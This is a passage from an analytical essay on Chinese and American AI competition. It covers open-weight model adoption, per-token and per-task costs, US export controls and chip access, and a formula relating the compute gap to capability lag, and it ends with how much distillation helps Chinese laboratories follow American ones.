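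The best models are not always the most popular. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but CAISI found that it had a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Size probably explains part of the difference. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and needs a server full of expensive chips, while many people can run a small model at home. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small one from ByteDance that writes captions for videos.

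A single download may also represent anything from a student who never opens the file to a hosting company that uses it to serve thousands of customers. A machine that fetches the files again each time it starts can add to the count with each fetch.

Derived models are better evidence that somebody did some work. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, more than any other family, according to Luong. By October, roughly 70% of derivatives on the site had a Chinese base model, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But the work may be slight, because the count includes merges of several models and compressed copies that need less memory but can do nothing new, as well as models trained for a new task. The count also leaves out some of the most valuable derivatives because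 they are proprietary. For example, Composer 2, the coding model of the American programming tool Cursor, is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Tokens and revenue

OpenRouter, the American marketplace for AI models, can see how many tokens each model processes for its customers. Businessweek reports that Chinese models overtook American ones among OpenRouter's users worldwide in June 2026 and had more than 60% of the market in July. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports a different measure from the House committees' findings: 60% of the tokens that American users requested on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

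People use OpenRouter largely because it makes switching between models easy, so it attracts customers who are likely to pick a cheap one. Its data omits people who pay for ChatGPT and banks that have contracts with Anthropic. The House committees worry that such data could instead "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies also run them on their own machines. Nobody knows the exact size of either omission, but among consumers, at least, the missing use of American models is enormous. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of visits to language-model websites in August 2025, and in December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits against DeepSeek's 451 million. Website visits don't capture the use of models inside other companies' products, which is where open models are most useful.

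A model's share of tokens is also a poor guide to its share of spending. In early December, MiniMax's newest model cost $3.10 per million output tokens and OpenAI's cost $40. If MiniMax's model supplied 60% of the tokens on some service and OpenAI's supplied the other 40%, MiniMax's would account for only about 10% of the spending.

Chinese models can therefore lead on OpenRouter even though 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese companies' revenue understates how useful their models are, because American hosting firms keep much of what customers pay for them. But revenue is the measure that matters most for funding the next model. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence told Businessweek that no Chinese lab yet had a clear path to profit, and that the labs would go on losing money for years if they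 kept their current strategy.

### Price per token and price per finished task

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House committees. Customers want finished work, though, and a cheap model may need more tokens or more attempts to produce it. If a customer can tell when an attempt has failed, and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

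cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model priced at $4 per million tokens that uses two million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $16 per finished task. A model priced at $12 per million tokens that uses one million per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $13.33, even though its tokens are three times as expensive. Including the time a person spends finding failures would increase the second model's advantage.

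DeepSeek and OpenAI charge different prices per token for new input, repeated input and output, so which company's model is cheaper depends on the job. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. For repeated input, which is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier steps of a long job, DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens and OpenAI charged 7.5 cents. At these prices, a 2,000-token answer about a new 10,000-token document costs 2.4 cents with V4 Pro and 1.7 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A long job with 100,000 tokens of new input, two million of repeated input and 50,000 of output costs 38 cents with V4 Pro and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

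CAISI measured what the two models cost to run on seven of its benchmarks. V4 was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that neither performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. Including those would probably help V4 slightly, because it solved at least as large a share of the tasks on all seven benchmarks. Among models of about equal ability, DeepSeek's was usually cheaper in the spring of 2026, but by far less than a factor of 30.

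Businessweek's own test gives a similar impression. With the evaluation company Vals AI, it gave seven models the same instructions for building an online shop for a fictional coffee company. Most of the shops worked fully, apart from a few design errors, but their costs differed widely:

| Model | Developer | Cost of building the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
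| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |

Fable 5 cost four times as much as Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 cost nearly three times as much as OpenAI's budget model. One shop is a tiny sample, and it was easy enough for most of the models that the result doesn't show whether Fable 5 is worth its price on harder tasks. On long programming projects, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded twice as often as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so the Chinese model would have to cost less than half as much per attempt to be cheaper per completed project, and it might never finish some projects.

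Prices for top Chinese models are also rising. According to Luong, Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Its successor, K3, was still cheaper than American frontier models, but ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* notes that it cost more than earlier Chinese open models.

### American customers

The San Francisco start-up Polsia, which sells AI agents that run parts of a business, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to MiniMax's M2.7. Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, told Businessweek that he would just use Anthropic if cost were no problem. He still uses Anthropic for work that customers are waiting for, and uses the Chinese model for overnight and background jobs.

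Larger companies have been cautious too. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, but told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that American providers run the few Chinese models it uses, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The delivery company DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, but told the House committees that it treats their output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. Businessweek also names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as a user.

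A Chinese model running on an American server need not send any data to China. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. But the model itself could still write insecure code or give politically slanted answers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English.

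### What Washington might restrict

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, American officials were considering procurement rules, security warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Commerce Department had also looked in 2025 at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not done so in response to the copying of American models. A listing might not achieve much, because the list mainly controls what others may export to a company. Zhipu has kept publishing weights since Commerce listed it in January 2025.

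The government has gone further with its own computers. An order that became public in October bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that these proposals are not law, and that the committees did not establish that the companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

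The committees' foreword compares the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model usually means changing software and testing the result rather than replacing hardware. But it can still be a lot of work for a company that has trained its own product on top of a Chinese base model. Cursor will be a useful test. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the company told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

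A ban on private use would be hard to enforce because the weights have already been widely copied. An employee of a leading Chinese laboratory suggested to Nikkei Asia that Congress could make it illegal to download and deploy them, which would at least deter companies (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). To give customers an alternative, the committees also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training.

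### The argument of "Two Loops"

Behind the committees' concern is the idea that use makes Chinese AI stronger. Luong gives the most detailed version. The argument has two feedback loops, one in software and one in the physical economy, and it depends on four premises:

1. Open weights and low prices bring wide adoption.
2. Adopters improve the models, and developers build on one another's work.
3. Adoption in factories, warehouses and robots produces industrial data that nobody can collect from the internet.
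4. The improvements and the data lead to better models, which bring further adoption.

The first premise is well supported for programmers and for companies that build their own products, but less so for consumers. Luong concedes that the success of Chinese open models has not clearly given China a larger share of the market for applications such as chatbots.

The second premise depends on how others run the model. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own server, the developer receives no prompts, complaints, payment or record of which answers worked. Unless the company shares something, the developer may not even know that the company uses the model. Airbnb says that its arrangement keeps its data separate, and Cursor owns Composer 2, the model produced by further training Kimi K2.5. A laboratory that serves customers itself can at least see where its model fails, even if its contracts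 prevent it from training on their data. A developer gives up some of that knowledge when it lets others host its model.

Users of an open model do help its developer by publishing derived models and research, reporting bugs and writing software that runs the model faster. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model directly once its weights are public, which is useful in a country short of Nvidia chips. Luong also argues that a popular open model helps a new company attract staff, investors and customers.

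The derived models themselves seem less useful to the leading laboratories. One of Luong's examples is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own, much larger R1. According to DeepSeek, it can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. This gave the public a good small model, but the knowledge went from the stronger model to the weaker one. American companies can also use whatever the community publishes, so the benefit doesn't stay in China.

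The evidence for the third premise shows that factories benefit from AI, but not that AI developers benefit in return. In one Guangdong factory, AI-assisted inspection with high-definition cameras reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. Luong does not show that the footage reached Alibaba or any other model developer. The paper also describes obstacles to sharing data. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Beijing is trying to change that with a national registration platform for public data and accounting rules that let companies record data as an asset.

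Even if the data did reach the developers, it would still have to improve general models for the fourth premise to hold. Pictures of faulty parts should help a model find faulty parts, but it is much less obvious that they would help a model write software or prove theorems, which most tests of the American lead measure. Some Chinese researchers believe that AI will become general by acting in the physical world. If they are right, factory and robot data could matter a great deal, but this research programme has not yet produced a result that would settle the question.

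Luong's case is stronger as an argument about who will profit from AI. Many industrial tasks need only a small, specialised model, and Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that such models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. China could gain a lasting advantage in manufacturing while its best general models stayed months behind. The lag estimates are compatible with this. Chinese models took the lead in downloads in August 2025, yet in May 2026 CAISI still estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The remaining gap is weak evidence against a strong software loop, since the loop may be slow and American spending was also rising.

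### Whether use matters at the frontier

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that adoption does not imply frontier progress. In a ChinaTalk essay of December 2026, she separates inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, from downstream developments, in which she includes open-weight use, diffusion through the economy and commercialisation. She says people often combine these factors into one impression that China is winning, although many of the factors are "not critical to frontier AI progress".

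Qian's points about data also count against the industrial loop. Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese, and China's big platforms have little incentive to share their data. She also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training would fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training would rise from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data and practice tasks, and raw records from a factory or an app are hard to turn into either. Qian considers China's industry for producing such data far less developed than America's.

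Money connects upstream and downstream, so the two are not entirely separate. A laboratory can spend its revenue on chips, staff and training data, and a widely used model can attract investors before it earns revenue. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading in January 2026. Use can therefore help a Chinese laboratory at the frontier even if it never sees the prompts of people who downloaded its model. But open weights do worst at earning money, since most of those people pay the developer nothing, and under export controls even a well-funded laboratory cannot buy all the chips it wants.

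## How a shortage of computing power produces a lag

A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. American laboratories have many times more compute than Chinese ones, and a short formula converts that advantage into an expected lag. With plausible inputs, the formula gives a lag of about a year, but most measured lags are between four and eight months.

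### How large the compute gap is

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times more compute than the top Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, that ratio already counts the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Lin Junyang, while he still led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times more compute, as reported in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

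The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%, a ratio of 5.3. 80,000 Hours gives the ratio between the countries as 16, but ChinaTalk describes 16 as the ratio between top laboratories, which fits the Federal Reserve's figures better.

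AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other users. If the US has about 5 times as much compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 16 times as much as a leading Chinese one, the American laboratory must have roughly three times as large a share of its country's compute. The ratio between laboratories is a better guide to the lag than the ratio between countries, because laboratories train the models.

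Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, since Chinese companies get less for their money. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they pay around 60% more for compute than they would without American sanctions. If American companies pay the lower price, a tenfold gap in spending means a 16-fold gap in compute.

### From a ratio to a number of months

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold every year and that the follower now has *r* times less than the leader. At some time in the past, *L* years ago, the leader had only as much as the follower has today. The leader's effective compute has since grown by a factor of *g* to the power *L*, and that factor must equal *r*:

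g^L = r, so L = ln r ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *L* is the lag in years. If the leader's hardware grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, *g* is 15. For a ratio of 16, the lag is 2.77 ÷ 2.71 = 1.02 years.

The growth rates are round numbers, and other values would change the lag a good deal. If *g* is 30, the lag is about 10 months. If *g* is 5, it is about 21 months, because the leader needed longer to multiply its compute by 16.

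The lag grows slowly with the ratio. At 15-fold growth, each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months:

| Comparison | Ratio | Expected lag at 15-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries' high-end compute (Federal Reserve, in Just Security) | 5.3 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's spending against MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined (Epoch AI) | Over 10 | Over 10 months |
| Top laboratories (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | 16 | 12 months |
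| American and Chinese laboratories (Lin Junyang, in eWeek) | 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 months |

The national ratio implies a lag of seven months, which matches the average lag that Epoch AI measured for China since 2023. The match is probably a coincidence, since no laboratory trains on the whole country's chips.

### IFP's 13 months and the assumptions behind it

IFP estimates that a ratio of 16 produces a lag of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based this conversion on how capabilities have historically risen with compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, adds that IFP measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under the formula, a 13-month lag means that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the 15-fold assumed above. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it is not independent evidence, because both calculations start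 from the same ratio.

The measured average lag of seven months is well short of the expected 13. At 15-fold growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 5, so Chinese laboratories perform as if they had more than three times the compute they have. IFP argues that they recover about half of the expected lag through distillation, which means training on American models' outputs. The 13-month estimate itself depends on several assumptions, which should be checked before accepting that explanation.

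One is that both sides are equally efficient. Scarcity gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to save compute, and DeepSeek has invented widely admired methods for doing so. Epoch AI suggests that a compute-poor laboratory may also be more willing to try a risky design, because it loses less when a training run fails. But finding better algorithms also takes compute. Even MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, save proportionally more compute at large scale, which favours whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI therefore thinks the compute-rich laboratories are more likely to innovate faster. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

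The formula can be unreliable for a single model, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative. For a ratio of 10, the formula gives a lag of ten months, but R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after little more than four months. Reasoning was a new technique at the time and raised efficiency far more than most inventions do, so a laboratory that worked it out quickly could build a better model than its compute would predict.

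The formula also assumes that both sides use the same algorithms. If a Chinese laboratory's algorithms were instead always as old as the American models it matches, efficiency gains would not help it catch up, and only growth in hardware would count. Setting *g* to 5 for this case gives a lag of 21 months. Knowledge travels between laboratories through published papers and people changing jobs, so the true lag should be nearer to 12 months than to 21. But a laboratory that learns of a method on the day a rival releases a model still has to train its own model with it, which may take three months.

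Finally, the ratio has to be fairly stable, because today's models were made with chips that the laboratories had months ago. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap has not changed much over the years, while CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said in June that China's compute deficit was growing. Slow growth in the deficit would make little difference to the lag at first. If American laboratories increased their compute fivefold in a year and Chinese ones fourfold, the ratio would go from 16 to 20 and the lag would lengthen by one month.

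CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a more basic objection to using totals. It argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one frontier training run, not as many as the United States has. The largest American run at the time used about 100,000 graphics processors, which xAI had installed in Memphis, and China could match that. A Chinese laboratory that put twice as large a share of its compute into its flagship model would halve the ratio for that model and shorten its lag by about three months, but it would have less compute left for the experiments that make a large run worthwhile. CSIS expects the advantage of concentration to fade, since a single frontier model may need millions of processors by 2030 if current trends continue.

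### Where Chinese laboratories get their chips

China makes few AI chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. If Chinese laboratories had to do without those chips, a 16-to-1 US advantage in compute would become 48-to-1, and the expected lag would grow from 12 months to 17.

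Chinese companies buy some of their American chips legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Instead, the companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

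Chip smuggling gets more attention than its known size deserves. In one case, a network that relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, a small sum compared with the tens of billions that the largest Chinese firms plan to invest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that Huawei ended up with about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, far more than the number of smuggled chips.

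Renting is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

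### Huawei's chips and the GLM models

The main difficulty for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is getting enough high-bandwidth memory. China cannot make enough, and the US has banned sales of it to China since December 2024. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 have Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

The chips are also weaker. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations a second) in the least precise arithmetic that AI models use, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 35 to 50, depending on the task. Huawei tries to make up for this by using more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 of them so closely that they work almost like one computer. If all of them were 950DTs, the machine's peak output would equal that of about 330 to 470 Rubin chips. The comparison is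 rough, because real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, is the best first-hand report on Zhipu's use of Huawei chips. It states that Zhipu trained "a version of GLM-5.2" on Huawei's Ascend chips. That version could be a second copy of the model, adapted to run on different hardware, so the report does not establish which chips were used to train the one that the public can download. Some accounts go further and claim that Zhipu trained its GLM models wholly on Huawei chips, and the company is usually cited as the example of one that no longer needs Nvidia. Practitioners at the conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Alvin Graylin, who spoke to them, concludes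 that China's frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, accessed through offshore partners.

Paul Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move to Huawei hardware gradually, starting with inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He thinks they will move pre-training for their flagship models only when the Atlas has proved reliable or Nvidia's chips have become too hard to get. The full Atlas system was not due until the last quarter of 2026, so no model released before then can show how well the system works for training.

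### The November 2026 rule on overseas rental

The new American rule on remote computing targets rented data centres. The Commerce Department acted after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. Two early signs suggest that the rule is having an effect. Reuters linked the delay in Zhipu's releases to reduced access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg found that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity.

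Zhipu's delay is also evidence against the claim that it trains entirely on Huawei chips, since a company that did so would not need the data centres abroad. But this is a single case, and laboratories miss deadlines for many reasons. It is harder to find other explanations for the spare capacity in Asia. 80,000 Hours had argued that chips kept from China do not go to waste, because American customers are short of compute and will take them. The idle machines suggest that this does not always happen, at least not in the first weeks.

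The full effect on the lag would take time to appear. A laboratory that loses half its chips keeps the models it has already trained, and its lag can grow by at most one month each month. The rule could also become less effective as Chinese companies find ways around it. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, and Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. At the time, Chinese companies could still rent computing power instead.

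### The argument over export controls

Anthropic credits the American lead in computing power to innovation and export controls, and wants the government to close the remaining loopholes. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from their difficulties. RAND, which does not have that interest, similarly argues that controls raise costs without being absolute barriers, and that these costs have substantially slowed China's progress. A single impressive Chinese model is weak evidence against this, because controls can hold back an industry without stopping any particular training run.

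In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu cited the controls as a constraint and warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. If so, they had a reason to exaggerate, but the lobbying would also suggest that they have a use for more chips.

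It is less clear how many months the controls add to the lag. If sanctions make compute 60% more expensive, as AI Futures Project estimates, Chinese laboratories with the same budgets would have 1.6 times as much compute without the sanctions. A 16-fold US advantage would then fall to 10-fold, and the expected lag would shrink by about two months. This rough figure is probably too low, because companies would also spend more if they could buy freely. But a lack of money would still limit them. Kyle Chan, in testimony to Congress in April 2026, blamed the compute shortage on limited capital as well as on the controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft's figure for 2025 alone was roughly $80 billion.

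Critics respond that the controls push China to develop its own versions of technology it used to buy. Graylin describes the shortage as a "managed condition" to which Chinese companies have adapted with offshore training, larger clusters and more efficient algorithms. These adaptations may be permanent even if Washington lifts its controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia.

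The claim about Chinese chips has some historical support. Within weeks of American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi Jinping told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". By 2026, however, Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H200 even though Washington allowed them. Loosening controls would therefore not necessarily win back the Chinese market or slow Huawei.

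Greater efficiency is a weaker argument against the controls, at least when it comes to the lag. Scarcity may well have made Chinese engineers more inventive, but American laboratories also benefit from their inventions, as ChinaTalk notes, and open-weight releases make those inventions easier to adopt. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, the ratio is still 16 once both sides have adopted it.

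Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, finds in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed Chinese chip production. Restrictions on the chips themselves have not stopped Chinese laboratories from making highly competitive models, though they may make it harder to serve those models to many customers. The tool restrictions also determine how soon Huawei could replace Nvidia. Chinese contacts told Graylin that China was about five years from a usable domestic version of the most advanced lithography machines, and projections in Congress put a Chinese equivalent of the H200 in 2028.

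Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about what happens after that. China is short of chips rather than energy, as Time points out, so it could quickly put more chips to use. Even then, the lag would shrink slowly. If Chinese laboratories cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, they would still be about six months behind, according to the formula.

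## How much Chinese laboratories gain by following American ones

IFP estimates that the compute shortage alone should put Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind, but Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. Part of the difference arises because a follower can copy methods that the leader has shown to work, buy training data after its price has fallen, and train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling in another rider's slipstream, where keeping up takes less effort.

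### Why followers learn cheaply

Many experiments fail, so a laboratory that copies a method saves research just by knowing that it worked. The best-known example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of its announcement in September 2024, and some used several times less training compute. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on how laboratories with little compute keep up, has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks, though this is hearsay.

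Copies made from little public information are often slightly worse than the originals. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, and within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact design. The team's program scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Waiting also makes data cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments, which are the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Some months later, the sellers often offer the same environments to more buyers at far lower prices. A follower might pay a tenth of the original price, to use ChinaTalk's example. Interconnects reports that American data companies sell to Chinese laboratories, but describes the size of the trade as uncertain.

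Distillation lets a laboratory generate large volumes of training data automatically, as Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate. It takes less computation than reinforcement learning because the stronger model has already learned to find solutions. Suppose a laboratory's own model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning would need about 100 attempts to get one correct solution to learn from, while a stronger model that solves the problem nine times out of ten can usually supply one on its first attempt. The laboratory can also use the stronger model to clean its existing data or grade its own model's answers, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

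The follower cannot overtake the leader just by copying methods the leader already uses, buying data that has already trained the leader's models, and imitating answers the leader's model can already give. ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly banned his AI staff from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites two press accounts of his reasons. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make Claude hard to surpass.

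Copying can still help a laboratory overtake the leader later. The laboratory can distil a strong model, improve the result with its own reinforcement learning, and use the resources it saved for original research. Ho notes that a laboratory that has caught up is in a better position to take the lead if it makes a breakthrough or gets more chips.

### What the distillation experiments found

The clearest public experiment is the one that produced R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI lists the results by size, counting only the parameters that a model uses for any one token:

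| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

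The smaller models retain some of R1's skills much better than others. The smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give a score of 25%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 87% of R1's GPQA score. Even that model has far fewer parameters than R1 has in total, though R1 uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

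Ho also estimated how much pre-training compute distillation saves. Distilled models needed several times less compute than ordinary ones to reach a given score on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. He distrusts both figures as a guide to general ability because they are so far apart. A laboratory that only wants a good mathematics score can get one with far less compute this way, but its model may do well on a few benchmarks and poorly elsewhere.

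Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, did better than the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. The institute used distillation along with other techniques, so distillation reduced the number of tokens Olmo 3 needed by at most a factor of six. A laboratory with a better teacher model might achieve a larger reduction.

OpenAI's own "mini" models are probably also several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But Ho notes that the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

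Ho calls this evidence patchy, but makes a "weak guess" from it that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. A fourfold gain, for example, would reduce the gap to 2.5-fold.

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much a real Chinese flagship model gains from distillation. According to CNAS, this would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models score closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be due to distillation or to a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

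### IFP's 6.5 months

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. In the lag formula, every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if it produces a lag of 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months takes two doublings, which is a fourfold gain:

13 × ln 4 ÷ ln 16 = 6.5

80,000 Hours likewise compares the effect of distillation to having four times as many chips. Other gains would leave quite different lags:

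| Gain in compute from distillation | Months recovered | Months still behind |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Fourfold (IFP) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Sixfold (the limit for Olmo 3) | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Tenfold | 10.8 | 2.2 |

The 6.5-month lag that remains in IFP's estimate is very close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. This match supports the estimate a little because, according to ChinaTalk, IFP based its figure on evidence such as the R1 experiments rather than simply subtracting the observed lag from 13 months, so the result could have been far from Epoch AI's. But those experiments are compatible with a wide range of gains, and IFP presumably knew the observed lag when it chose a figure. Measured lags of four to eight months would fit any gain from about threefold to sevenfold.

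The close match is also slightly suspicious, because it leaves no room for other causes. Chinese laboratories also save compute through clever engineering, buy data at lower prices and spend less time testing models before release. If distillation accounts for the whole difference, these advantages contribute nothing. ChinaTalk suspects that fast following as a whole is worth a bit more than 6.5 months. But if the lag between laboratories is about nine months, as ChinaTalk also estimates after allowing for unreleased models, only four of the 13 months need explaining, which would take a gain of little more than twofold.

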